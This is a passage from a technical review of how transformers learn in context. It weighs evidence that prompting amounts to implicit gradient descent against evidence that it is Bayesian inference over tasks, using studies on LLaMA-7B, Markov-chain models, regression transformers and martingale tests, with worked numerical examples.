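In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in what Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. Fine-tuning sends the error backwards through the network, so in a 24-layer model the update to layer 5 depends on the weights of layers 6 to 24. In a forward pass, however, the demonstrations' effect on layer 5 depends only on the first five layers. In-context learning therefore cannot match ordinary fine-tuning layer by layer, except by coincidence.

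Deutch and colleagues tried to improve the hypothesis by making each layer's update independent of later layers. In their variant, each layer predicts the next token, using the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vectors into predictions, and takes a gradient step on its own error. No error passes between layers. This matched prompting better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention weights, although both scores fell on the news task.

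Even the higher scores are low, and Deutch and colleagues make only modest claims about them. Layer-by-layer training produced larger gradients than ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain part of the improvement. They also tested only one model, and four of their six data sets cover similar short classification tasks.

None of this applies directly to the small implicit model in the regression experiments, because a single attention layer can compute its gradient step. Deutch and colleagues make the same distinction and criticise the stronger claim that the transformer fine-tunes itself. They also mention a construction by Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) in which a transformer's forward pass simulates the forward and backward passes of a smaller transformer inside it. That would avoid the problem of layer causality, but Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models do it.

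### The order of the demonstrations

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) put the claim in a form that is easier to refute. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, they ask whether learning from a prompt is equivalent to gradient descent on all or part of the model, for every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task.

Shen and colleagues first argue that in-context learning is not equivalent to gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages the gradients of all examples, so it returns the same model in any order, but language models are known to be sensitive to the order of their demonstrations. Shen and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, by giving it eight news articles in ten different orders and measuring how much its output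 probabilities varied.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also process the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, and the order then matters. But Shen and colleagues had already tried two such methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which adapts its step sizes. They found that LLaMA-7B was still considerably more sensitive to order when it learned from the prompt than when it was trained with these methods.

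The argument is also weaker against a small implicit model than it first appears. In GPT-style models, a token cannot attend to later tokens, and this alone makes the construction of von Oswald and colleagues sensitive to order. For example, with the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 2), the query 3, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, two steps of ordinary gradient descent give an answer of 2.70. Suppose the two-layer construction keeps its gradient-descent matrices in both layers, but each demonstration's label receives corrections only from that demonstration and earlier ones. The answer is then 2.82 in the given order and 2.94 in the reverse order. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out ordinary batch gradient descent, but not every algorithm of this family. Whether such an algorithm would be as sensitive as LLaMA-7B is an open question.

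### Weights and outputs in LLaMA-7B

The hand-built matrices of von Oswald and colleagues consist mostly of zeros. Shen and colleagues report that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA-7B's trained matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. The model therefore does not contain the construction as written, which was never likely. A linear change of coordinates in the token vectors, with matching changes to the matrices, can make all the zero entries nonzero without altering what linear attention computes. The trained matrices should therefore be compared with the construction only after allowing for such changes, which is far harder in a large model than in one layer.

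Shen and colleagues then compared the outputs directly. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight demonstrations, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, either in the middle of the network or near the top. They chose the value matrices because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the implicit model's starting weights there.

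For each query, they took the ten most probable next tokens under prompting and under fine-tuning and counted how many appeared in both lists. The two lists consistently shared fewer tokens than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order.

When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and training time, most pairs also overlapped little. The small overlap between prompting and the fine-tuning runs they tried is therefore weaker evidence that prompting differs from gradient descent than it would be if those runs had mostly agreed with each other.

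Accuracy showed a clearer difference. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69%. On SST2 the figures were 49% and 75%. Shen and colleagues report that prompting usually did better than fine-tuning with the same few demonstrations and improved faster as they added more. They suggest that fine-tuning overfits on so few examples, while a prompted model may recognise the task and draw on what it already knows. (They counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable of all tokens, so these scores can fall below what guessing among the labels would give.)

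This is good evidence that reading eight examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning billions of weights on them. It is weaker evidence against a small implicit model, because fitting a few weights on top of good features needs much less data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all the parts of the network that might serve as the implicit model, and the few they tried cannot rule out the others. Fine-tuning a value matrix is also an imperfect stand-in for training the implicit model. In the construction, the starting weights fill only one block of that matrix, and the inner objective is a squared error on internal features, whereas Shen and colleagues trained the matrix to predict label tokens. The implicit model may not correspond to any subset of the weights, since its current state is held in the activations.

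### Tests on newer models

These models are old and small by current standards. LLaMA-7B dates from February 2023, and the GPT models Dai and colleagues used are older. Later work has extended the comparisons to newer open models, but not to very large ones.

*IA2* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion weights on demonstrations until training converged, then compared each model's activations with those of the original model reading the same demonstrations. The two sets of activations were not aligned in any of the models. Training a model first to produce activations closer to those from prompting, and then fine-tuning it in the ordinary way, brought it closer to its prompted state and made it perform much better. So there are weight changes that approximately imitate the prompt, but ordinary gradient descent on the demonstrations doesn't find them.

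*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends Dherin and colleagues' identity to the Llama and Gemma architectures, so one can calculate the weight change equivalent to a given context. Like the original, the extended identity would hold even for an untrained model, so it doesn't test whether pretrained models learn from prompts by gradient descent.

The broadest comparison so far, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on invented languages. These could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. A grammar with fixed rule probabilities generated each language's strings, which were made of digits, letters or rare tokens. The study gave each model sample strings, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, without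 any instruction.

A string's probability can differ between models, or between two states of one model, for reasons unrelated to the grammar. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compared each model's probabilities for correct strings and for incorrect ones that differed by a single edit. Their score is the chance that the model gives a random correct string a higher probability than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, scores varied widely, from an average of 0.78 for the Qwen models to 0.59 for Llama-3. The older Llama-2 models did much better than Llama-3. Rare tokens made learning from the prompt harder, even when the grammar stayed the same.

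To compare inductive biases, they gave the same new strings to a prompted and a fine-tuned version of each model and correlated the losses. A high correlation means that the strings that are hard to predict for one version are also hard for the other. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Prompting and fine-tuning thus have similar biases while a model has only partly learned a language, but these biases become less similar as it learns more.

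The early similarity may owe little to a shared algorithm. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, and after only a few examples, pretraining still largely determines which strings are easy to predict. The later divergence is harder to explain if prompting is a form of fine-tuning, because two learners that approach the same true probabilities should increasingly agree. But some of the divergence could come from the measure. In the grammar that Ghosh and colleagues print, the options at each choice between rules are equally likely, so most strings should be about equally predictable per token to a learner that has mastered it. The remaining differences between strings, on which the correlation depends, may then be largely noise. The study also compares only outputs, so it doesn't show how a prompted model arrives at its probabilities.

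### Recognising a task

According to the main rival account, demonstrations mostly indicate which already-learned task a language model should perform. Bayesian theories describe this as inference over tasks. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of Germany?" A model trained on much of the internet can produce the answer, but its training data also includes quizzes in which another question comes next. Earlier questions with correct answers indicate that an answer should follow. They don't supply the answer, Berlin, which the model learned in pretraining.

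Experiments with wrong labels can separate the two accounts. Suppose the labels in a sentiment prompt are +1 and −1, assigned at random. One gradient step from zero then predicts a weighted sum of random labels, which is positive or negative by chance. A model that fits a rule from scratch should therefore do no better than guessing. A model that only needs to recognise the task should do almost as well as before, since the prompt still shows film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative".

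In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, demonstrations with random labels. This barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Performance depended more on whether the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. This is strong evidence against an implicit model fitted from scratch, but weaker evidence against one that starts from a good guess, which training could have provided, and takes only small steps away from it.

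Flipped labels are a stricter test, because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining instead of just withholding information. If the demonstrations label every positive review "negative" and vice versa, a model that fits them should score below chance against the true labels, while one that ignores the pairing of reviews and labels should score as usual. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that small models largely kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, whereas large ones followed the demonstrations. Large models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning in the task can't be guessed from the words.

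So recognition cannot be the whole explanation, at least in large models. The invented grammars are further evidence of this, since scores rose with the number of examples even though there was no known language to recognise. But a model can follow its demonstrations without gradient descent. It might copy the label of the most similar input or, for the grammars, track which tokens tend to follow which.

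### Function vectors and attention heads

Researchers have also looked inside models for the parts that respond to demonstrations. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it, play a major role in in-context learning generally. In 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently described what are now called function vectors. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. It is extracted from a model's activations as the model reads demonstrations, and adding it to the activations for a new prompt makes the model perform the task without demonstrations.

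Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the heads that carry function vectors, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so they no longer matched the inputs, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head was passing on information about the task.

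Yin and Steinhardt then disabled the heads with the highest scores, by fixing each one's output at its average over all tasks, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy sharply, especially in larger models. Disabling the induction heads reduced it less, and part of that drop occurred because some heads score highly on both measures. When they left the strongest function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random.

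Their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues largely because the two groups measured in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. By that measure, disabling induction heads reduced in-context learning more than disabling function-vector heads did in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

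In the Pythia family of models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

Function vectors fit the recognition account well. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of attention heads for a task, averaged each head's output over many different sets of demonstrations, and summed the averages into one vector. In most of their models, inserting this vector into a prompt with shuffled answers restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling. One vector was enough to start the right task, which suggests that the prompt may only have to select the task.

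But a model that fitted a rule by gradient descent could also produce such a vector. In the regression experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, the late layers of the transformer held the fitted weights of the implicit model. Like a function vector, these weights describe the task compactly, come out similar for different demonstrations of the same rule, and can be applied to a new query. Dherin and colleagues also note that part of their implicit weight update, the constant vector added after the perceptron, resembles a function vector. Both accounts therefore predict that demonstrations will leave something like a function vector in the activations. Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks that a model has probably met in training, so their experiments don't show how the same heads would come to represent a rule the model has never seen.

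## Is the model minimising a loss or inferring the task?

Bayesian inference makes precise the idea that a language model recognises its task from the demonstrations. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each possible task before seeing any data. Each demonstration shifts probability towards the tasks under which it was likely, and the updated probabilities form the posterior. To answer a query, the learner averages the predictions of all tasks, weighted by the posterior. This procedure is defined without a loss or a gradient, but on some problems it gives the same answer as fitting a model to the context.

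### A prior learned from documents

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain where a language model could get such a prior. They assume that a hidden concept, such as the usual plan of a short biography, shapes each training document. To predict the later sentences well, the model must infer the concept from the earlier ones, and it can do the same with a prompt. Their example lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies tend to give a nationality after a name, so the first two lines make that concept probable. The model's prediction is

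$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;\, p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})$$

and as examples accumulate, the last factor concentrates on the right concept. If each example is on average half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative probability by a factor of 1,024.

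Inferring the task is difficult because prompts look unlike training text. In a biography, an occupation might follow "German", but "Mahatma Gandhi" hardly ever would. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples can obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurred in training.

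"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests its theory on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It did not improve with more or longer examples when the training text had only one concept, and the models failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if they were choosing among the concepts seen in training. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without attention and so cannot use an attention layer's gradient step, did better than the transformers. With the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM reached 96% accuracy and the best transformer 85%.

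### One demonstration, two answers

Linear regression allows an exact comparison. Suppose the true weight $w$ comes from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}$$

Multiplying this by $2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge regression loss with penalty $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Because the posterior is Gaussian, its mean is at its peak, so ridge regression computes the posterior mean.

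Take a single demonstration, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, with both variances equal to 1. A weight of 2 fits it perfectly. The ridge formula gives

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 2}{1^2 + 1} = 1$$

The label could be 2 because the weight is large or because the noise happened to be positive. If the weight and the noise have equal variances, the best guess attributes half of the label to each. The posterior over the weight has mean 1 and variance ½, so estimating the weight as 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while estimating it as 2 gives 1.5. A well-trained model should therefore not fit its context as closely as it can.

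Gradient descent can still produce the Bayesian answer. The loss on the demonstration is $\frac12(w-2)^2$, which has a slope of −2 at $w = 0$, so one step from there with learning rate 0.5 gives a weight of 1. The forward pass reduces the loss on its context but stops halfway to the minimum. The right stopping point depends on the noise, the prior and the amount of data. With $N$ demonstrations at $x = 1$, the Bayesian weight is $N/(N+1)$ times the average label, so a single step from zero on the average loss needs a learning rate of $N/(N+1)$.

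When the labels contain no noise, the penalty vanishes and the two answers are the same. Many of the algorithm-identification experiments used noise-free labels, so a match with least squares in them supports both accounts equally.

A Bayesian learner also represents its uncertainty. For the query 3 in the example, its prediction has mean 3 and variance 1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5, where the second term comes from not knowing the weight. A learner that treated a weight of 1 as certain would give the same mean with a variance of 1. The regression transformers output a single number, so this difference is not visible in their predictions, whereas a language model outputs probabilities.

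### Learning from a limited set of tasks

The agreement between the two accounts also depends on the Gaussian prior. Suppose instead that every training prompt used a weight of either 0 or 3, equally often. The Bayesian weight is then an average of the training weights $w^{(k)}$, in which a rule counts for less the worse it fits:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_k e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}\; w^{(k)}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_k = \sum_i \big(w^{(k)} x_i - y_i\big)^2$$

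For the demonstration 1 → 2, the weight 0 has a squared error of 4 and the weight 3 has a squared error of 1, so the learner's average weight is 2.45. After ten copies of the demonstration, the average is almost exactly 3, even though each copy is evidence for a weight of 2, because 0 and 3 are the only weights this learner allows and 3 has the smaller error. Ridge regression gives 1.82 after ten copies and approaches 2 with more.

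In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these two predictors a transformer learns. They drew a fixed set of weight vectors from a Gaussian, one per task, and trained an eight-layer transformer on those tasks alone, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt. Inputs had 8 dimensions, prompts held up to 16 examples, and the noise had variance 0.25. They then tested the model on its training tasks and on new ones from the same Gaussian.

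When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the finite-task predictor above, close to optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. When trained on more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the finite-task predictor.

To locate a threshold, they kept the set of tasks fixed and trained the model on more sequences from each task. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the model specialise further in its training tasks, as expected. With 32,768 or more, it moved the model closer to ridge regression. In a smaller, four-layer model, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

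The finite-task predictor has the lowest possible training loss at every level of task diversity, so a model above the diversity threshold has a higher training loss but can solve new tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore call its behaviour non-Bayesian, meaning that inference over the training tasks cannot explain it. To test whether the model was just remembering its training tasks imprecisely, they replaced each task in the finite-task predictor with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

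The low-diversity result also bears on the optimisation account, because it shows that the architecture does not force a complete transformer to fit a linear model to the context. Ordinary gradient descent from zero gives the same answer however many tasks were in the training set, but a complete transformer trained on 64 tasks gives a different one. A single layer of linear attention is more constrained, because it cannot compute the exponentials in the finite-task formula.

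### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict when a model will adopt each strategy. They call the finite-task predictor memorising and the other one generalising, and they find the same pair in three settings: linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. A transformer's predictions, they propose, are a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on how well each explains the training data and how complicated it is:

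$$\log\frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{generalising})} = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the length of training and $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss. $K$ is the complexity of a predictor, estimated as the compressed size of its code and data. The memorising predictor must store every task, so its compressed size grows with task diversity. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to a trained model's predictions.

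Early in training the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. The loss term grows with training, and the model switches to memorising when the two are equal. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed to reach the switch. This explains why other researchers had seen a transformer learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability.

With three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the formula also predicted the behaviour of models trained under conditions left out of the fit. It explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions in linear regression, and was similarly close in the other two settings. Transformers with wider perceptrons memorised more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was weaker.

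Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the threshold reported by Raventós and colleagues. In the urn experiments, even models trained on very many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, so the apparent threshold could be a switch that takes too long to observe. Under their formula, however, the wait can become practically infinite once there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers. The urn task is also much simpler than regression in eight dimensions, so the drift does not show that the regression models would eventually memorise.

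They also object to the label "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a learner that assumes tasks come from the full Gaussian distribution, and a learner that prefers simple predictors may reasonably assume this after seeing thousands of examples from that distribution. They think it is more useful to ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This claim is easier to defend, but it risks becoming empty because a suitable prior can rationalise a great deal of behaviour. Their own version avoids this because the compressed file sizes fix most of the prior in advance, and the formula then has to predict new cases. However, their theory covers only two predictors and was tested on sequences from the training tasks, and they consider their link between file size and how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement too simple.

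### Two circuits for two strategies

Matching a network's predictions cannot show how the network produces them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the computation in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Their chains had ten states, and each training sequence came from one of $K$ chains fixed in advance. A model can memorise or generalise, and can do either using the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. This gives the four phases they found, of which only the two that use pairs are optimal.

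The optimal generalising circuit is an induction head. It averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state to get their observed frequencies.

The optimal memorising circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, works differently. The first layer turns every neighbouring pair of states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last perceptron combines the average with the current state to predict the next one. An average of this kind is well suited to Bayesian inference. If all chains are equally common in training, then up to a constant

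$$\log p(\text{chain } k \mid s_0, \dots, s_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_k(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$$

so each pair makes its own contribution to the posterior, and the contributions simply add up.

Two experiments support this reading. Linear decoders recovered the posterior over chains from the averaged vector better than they recovered the observed pair frequencies. When the researchers transplanted the vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the model predicted according to chain B. Most of the evidence for gradient descent in deeper models does not include an intervention like this second experiment.

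The model's behaviour changed at two thresholds, about 94 chains and about 7,000. Below the first, it went straight to memorising. Between the two, it formed an induction head first and memorised later. Above the second, it seemed to generalise permanently. The lower threshold depends on whether the model learns the induction head or the memorising circuit faster. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was reading raised it about tenfold. Near this threshold, some models formed an induction head and others never did, even though they differed only in their random starting weights.

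The upper threshold seems to reflect capacity, mainly that of the last perceptron, which has to turn the averaged vector into the right probabilities. The threshold's value is extrapolated from how much longer the model takes to memorise as chains are added, since no finite experiment can show that a model will never memorise.

The two circuits do not match the two strategies exactly. In a reduced model without an induction head, the task recognition head also learned to generalise when there were enough different chains and the vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. Finding a vector that represents the task therefore does not show that the model is choosing from a stored list.

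### A test that needs no prior

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks, so they could calculate the Bayesian answer. But the prior of a language model trained on internet text is unknown. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) therefore uses a property that any Bayesian learner must have, whatever its prior, as long as the order of the data carries no information.

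Take Laplace's rule for coin tosses, which after three heads in four tosses gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Now let the learner invent the next toss from its own prediction and treat it as real. With probability 2/3 it invents a head and moves to 5/7, and with probability 1/3 it invents a tail and moves to 4/7. On average,

$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac57 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac47 = \tfrac23$$

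The average has not moved, and it should not, because the invented toss contains no new information. This is the martingale property. A model that moved to 90% after an invented head and to 50% after an invented tail would average 77%, so its average prediction would have shifted because of data it made up. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

Researchers gave language models a series of coin tosses, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or short statements about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, and had the models continue each series many times. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 tosses fell outside that range more often. Every model tested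 on the Gaussian numbers except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient statements.

If a model is doing Bayesian inference, its uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as it sees more real data. For coin tosses, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but at close to the Bayesian rate in Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. This seems right for the exact hypothesis. The long continuations are the weakest evidence because, as they point out, a model may slip into another kind of text. If the chance of this is 1% at each toss, it will happen in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. The failures on short continuations of Gaussian numbers are harder to explain away. All the models date from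 2023 or earlier, and the data were much simpler than ordinary prompts.

The martingale test is also limited as evidence about gradient descent, because some gradient learners pass it. One such learner moves its estimate $p$ a tenth of the way towards each new toss, which is a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 on half the squared error for that toss. From $p = 2/3$ it moves to 0.7 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. Weighted by the learner's own predictions, these average 2/3, so it passes. It is not Bayesian in the required sense, because recent tosses count for more than old ones, and it would fail the check on uncertainty. A model that fails the martingale test is therefore not this kind of gradient learner either.

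### Replies to the martingale test

Some later work suggests that exact agreement is too strict a standard. *Position* (2025) applies the test to prior-fitted networks, which learn to make Bayesian predictions by training on artificial data sets drawn from a chosen prior. Even their predictions became slightly overconfident over the first few generated data points before they satisfied the martingale property. A small violation therefore doesn't rule out approximate inference.

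*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related objection that transformers respond to the order of their examples. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's position. They measure how far a model is from a Bayesian predictor by the extra bits the model needs to encode the data, and report that its predictions are closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a maximum-likelihood learner, which uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities.

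The gap was largest when there were few data, but there it is weak evidence of Bayesian inference. After one coin flip that lands heads, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 100% and the Bayesian estimate is 67%, so any learner that hedges will be closer to the Bayesian estimate. A model can also be close to Bayesian on average and still fail the martingale test, so this result is compatible with that of Falck and colleagues.

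Other papers treat the property as a goal. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) proves that if a model's predictions meet a condition that makes them a martingale, generating possible future data amounts to Bayesian inference about the hidden task. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) acknowledges that language models are only approximately Bayesian over long generations, and tries to restore the property by making generation insensitive to order and filtering out continuations that violate it.

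### The answer and the procedure

Bayesian inference specifies the right answer given a prior and some data, but not how to compute it. Gradient descent is a procedure for computing an answer, so both descriptions can be true of the same model. In the example with a single demonstration, the weight 1 is both the posterior mean and the result of one gradient step with learning rate 0.5. In the one-layer linear models, the gradient step is the best available approximation to the Bayesian answer.

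Different procedures can also give the same answer. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that two ways of adapting to a context, adjusting parameters explicitly and routing information implicitly, are both equivalent to kernel ridge regression if the loss is squared error, the prediction is linear and the features are fixed. Similarly, the induction head in the Markov-chain models only looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed. If a vector with a single 1 represents each state, its output also minimises a squared error on the context, because the linear map that best predicts the next vector by least squares is the table of observed transition frequencies.

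We can see which procedure the model uses when the prompt differs from those in training. Suppose a layer has a built-in learning rate of 0.5, which gives the Bayesian answer for one demonstration at $x = 1$. If the demonstration is 2 → 4 instead, with the same prior and noise, the Bayesian weight is 8/5 = 1.6, but the layer's gradient step gives a weight of 4. The one-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues made this kind of error when the inputs covered a wider range than in training. We would not expect this error from inference with the right prior.

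## What biases would in-context gradient descent have?

A prompt rarely contains enough demonstrations to determine a single rule. When several rules fit equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. For gradient descent, this bias depends on where it starts, how many steps it takes and how large they are, which features it uses, and the order in which it processes the data. Each of these leads to a prediction that researchers can test with a suitable prompt.

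### Fewer demonstrations than weights

Suppose a prompt contains a single demonstration, with input $x = (2, 1)$ and target $y = 5$. To fit it, the weights must satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, which (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all do. As an earlier example showed, gradient descent from zero only moves the weights along the demonstrated input, so it ends at (2, 1).

This is the smallest-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that fits. Its length is about 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (2.5, 0). Any other fit is this vector plus one at right angles to the demonstrated input, so it is longer.

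A learner that prefers sparse rules, which use as few inputs as possible, would choose (2.5, 0). Lasso, the standard method for sparse rules, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 3 for (2, 1) and 2.5 for (2.5, 0), so with a very small penalty Lasso gives weights close to (2.5, 0). The two learners make clearly different predictions for the query (1, −2). Gradient descent from zero predicts 0 because the query is at right angles to the demonstration, while the sparse rule predicts 2.5.

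Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on rules with 20 inputs. They then held the demonstrations fixed and measured how the model's answer changed as the query varied, which gives its local weights. For every number of demonstrations, these weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the smallest-norm fit. When the query was at right angles to all the demonstrations, the model's answer was close to 0.

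These results are consistent with gradient descent, but they don't show that the model uses it. The true weights in training came from a Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, so the demonstrations contain no information about the part of the weight vector at right angles to their inputs, and the best guess for that part is zero. The smallest-norm fit makes the same guess, and Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, note that it is Bayes-optimal here. To separate a bias of the algorithm from a bias of the training data, researchers have to train on rules for which the smallest-norm fit is a poor guess.

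Garg and colleagues did this with rules in which only 3 of the 20 weights were non-zero. The table gives errors as a share of the error from always answering 0. The last column is calculated from the fact that $k$ demonstrations in random directions capture on average $k/20$ of the squared length of any weight vector, and the smallest-norm fit misses the rest.

| Demonstrations | Trained transformer | Lasso | Smallest-norm fit |
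|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The transformer learned to exploit sparsity about as well as Lasso does, so its bias towards the smallest-norm solution disappeared when it no longer helped on the training tasks.

This rules out plain gradient descent from zero on the original inputs, but not every gradient method. Proximal gradient descent, for example, computes Lasso by taking an ordinary gradient step and then moving each weight a fixed distance towards zero, stopping at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, the first gradient step in the example gives (1, 0.5), which shrinks to (0.9, 0.4). Further steps lead to (2.25, 0). *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can approximate Lasso in its forward pass. Its construction needs a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to the number of non-zero weights,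 but only logarithmically with the number of inputs. The proof shows that the architecture allows a sparse bias, but not that the transformer of Garg and colleagues uses this algorithm.

The starting point also matters, because gradient descent ends at the fit closest to where it began. From (3, 0) it would reach (2.6, −0.2) instead of (2, 1). Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on tasks for which no single starting point is good. Each rule had ten weights. The first was 3 in half the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the rest came from a standard Gaussian.

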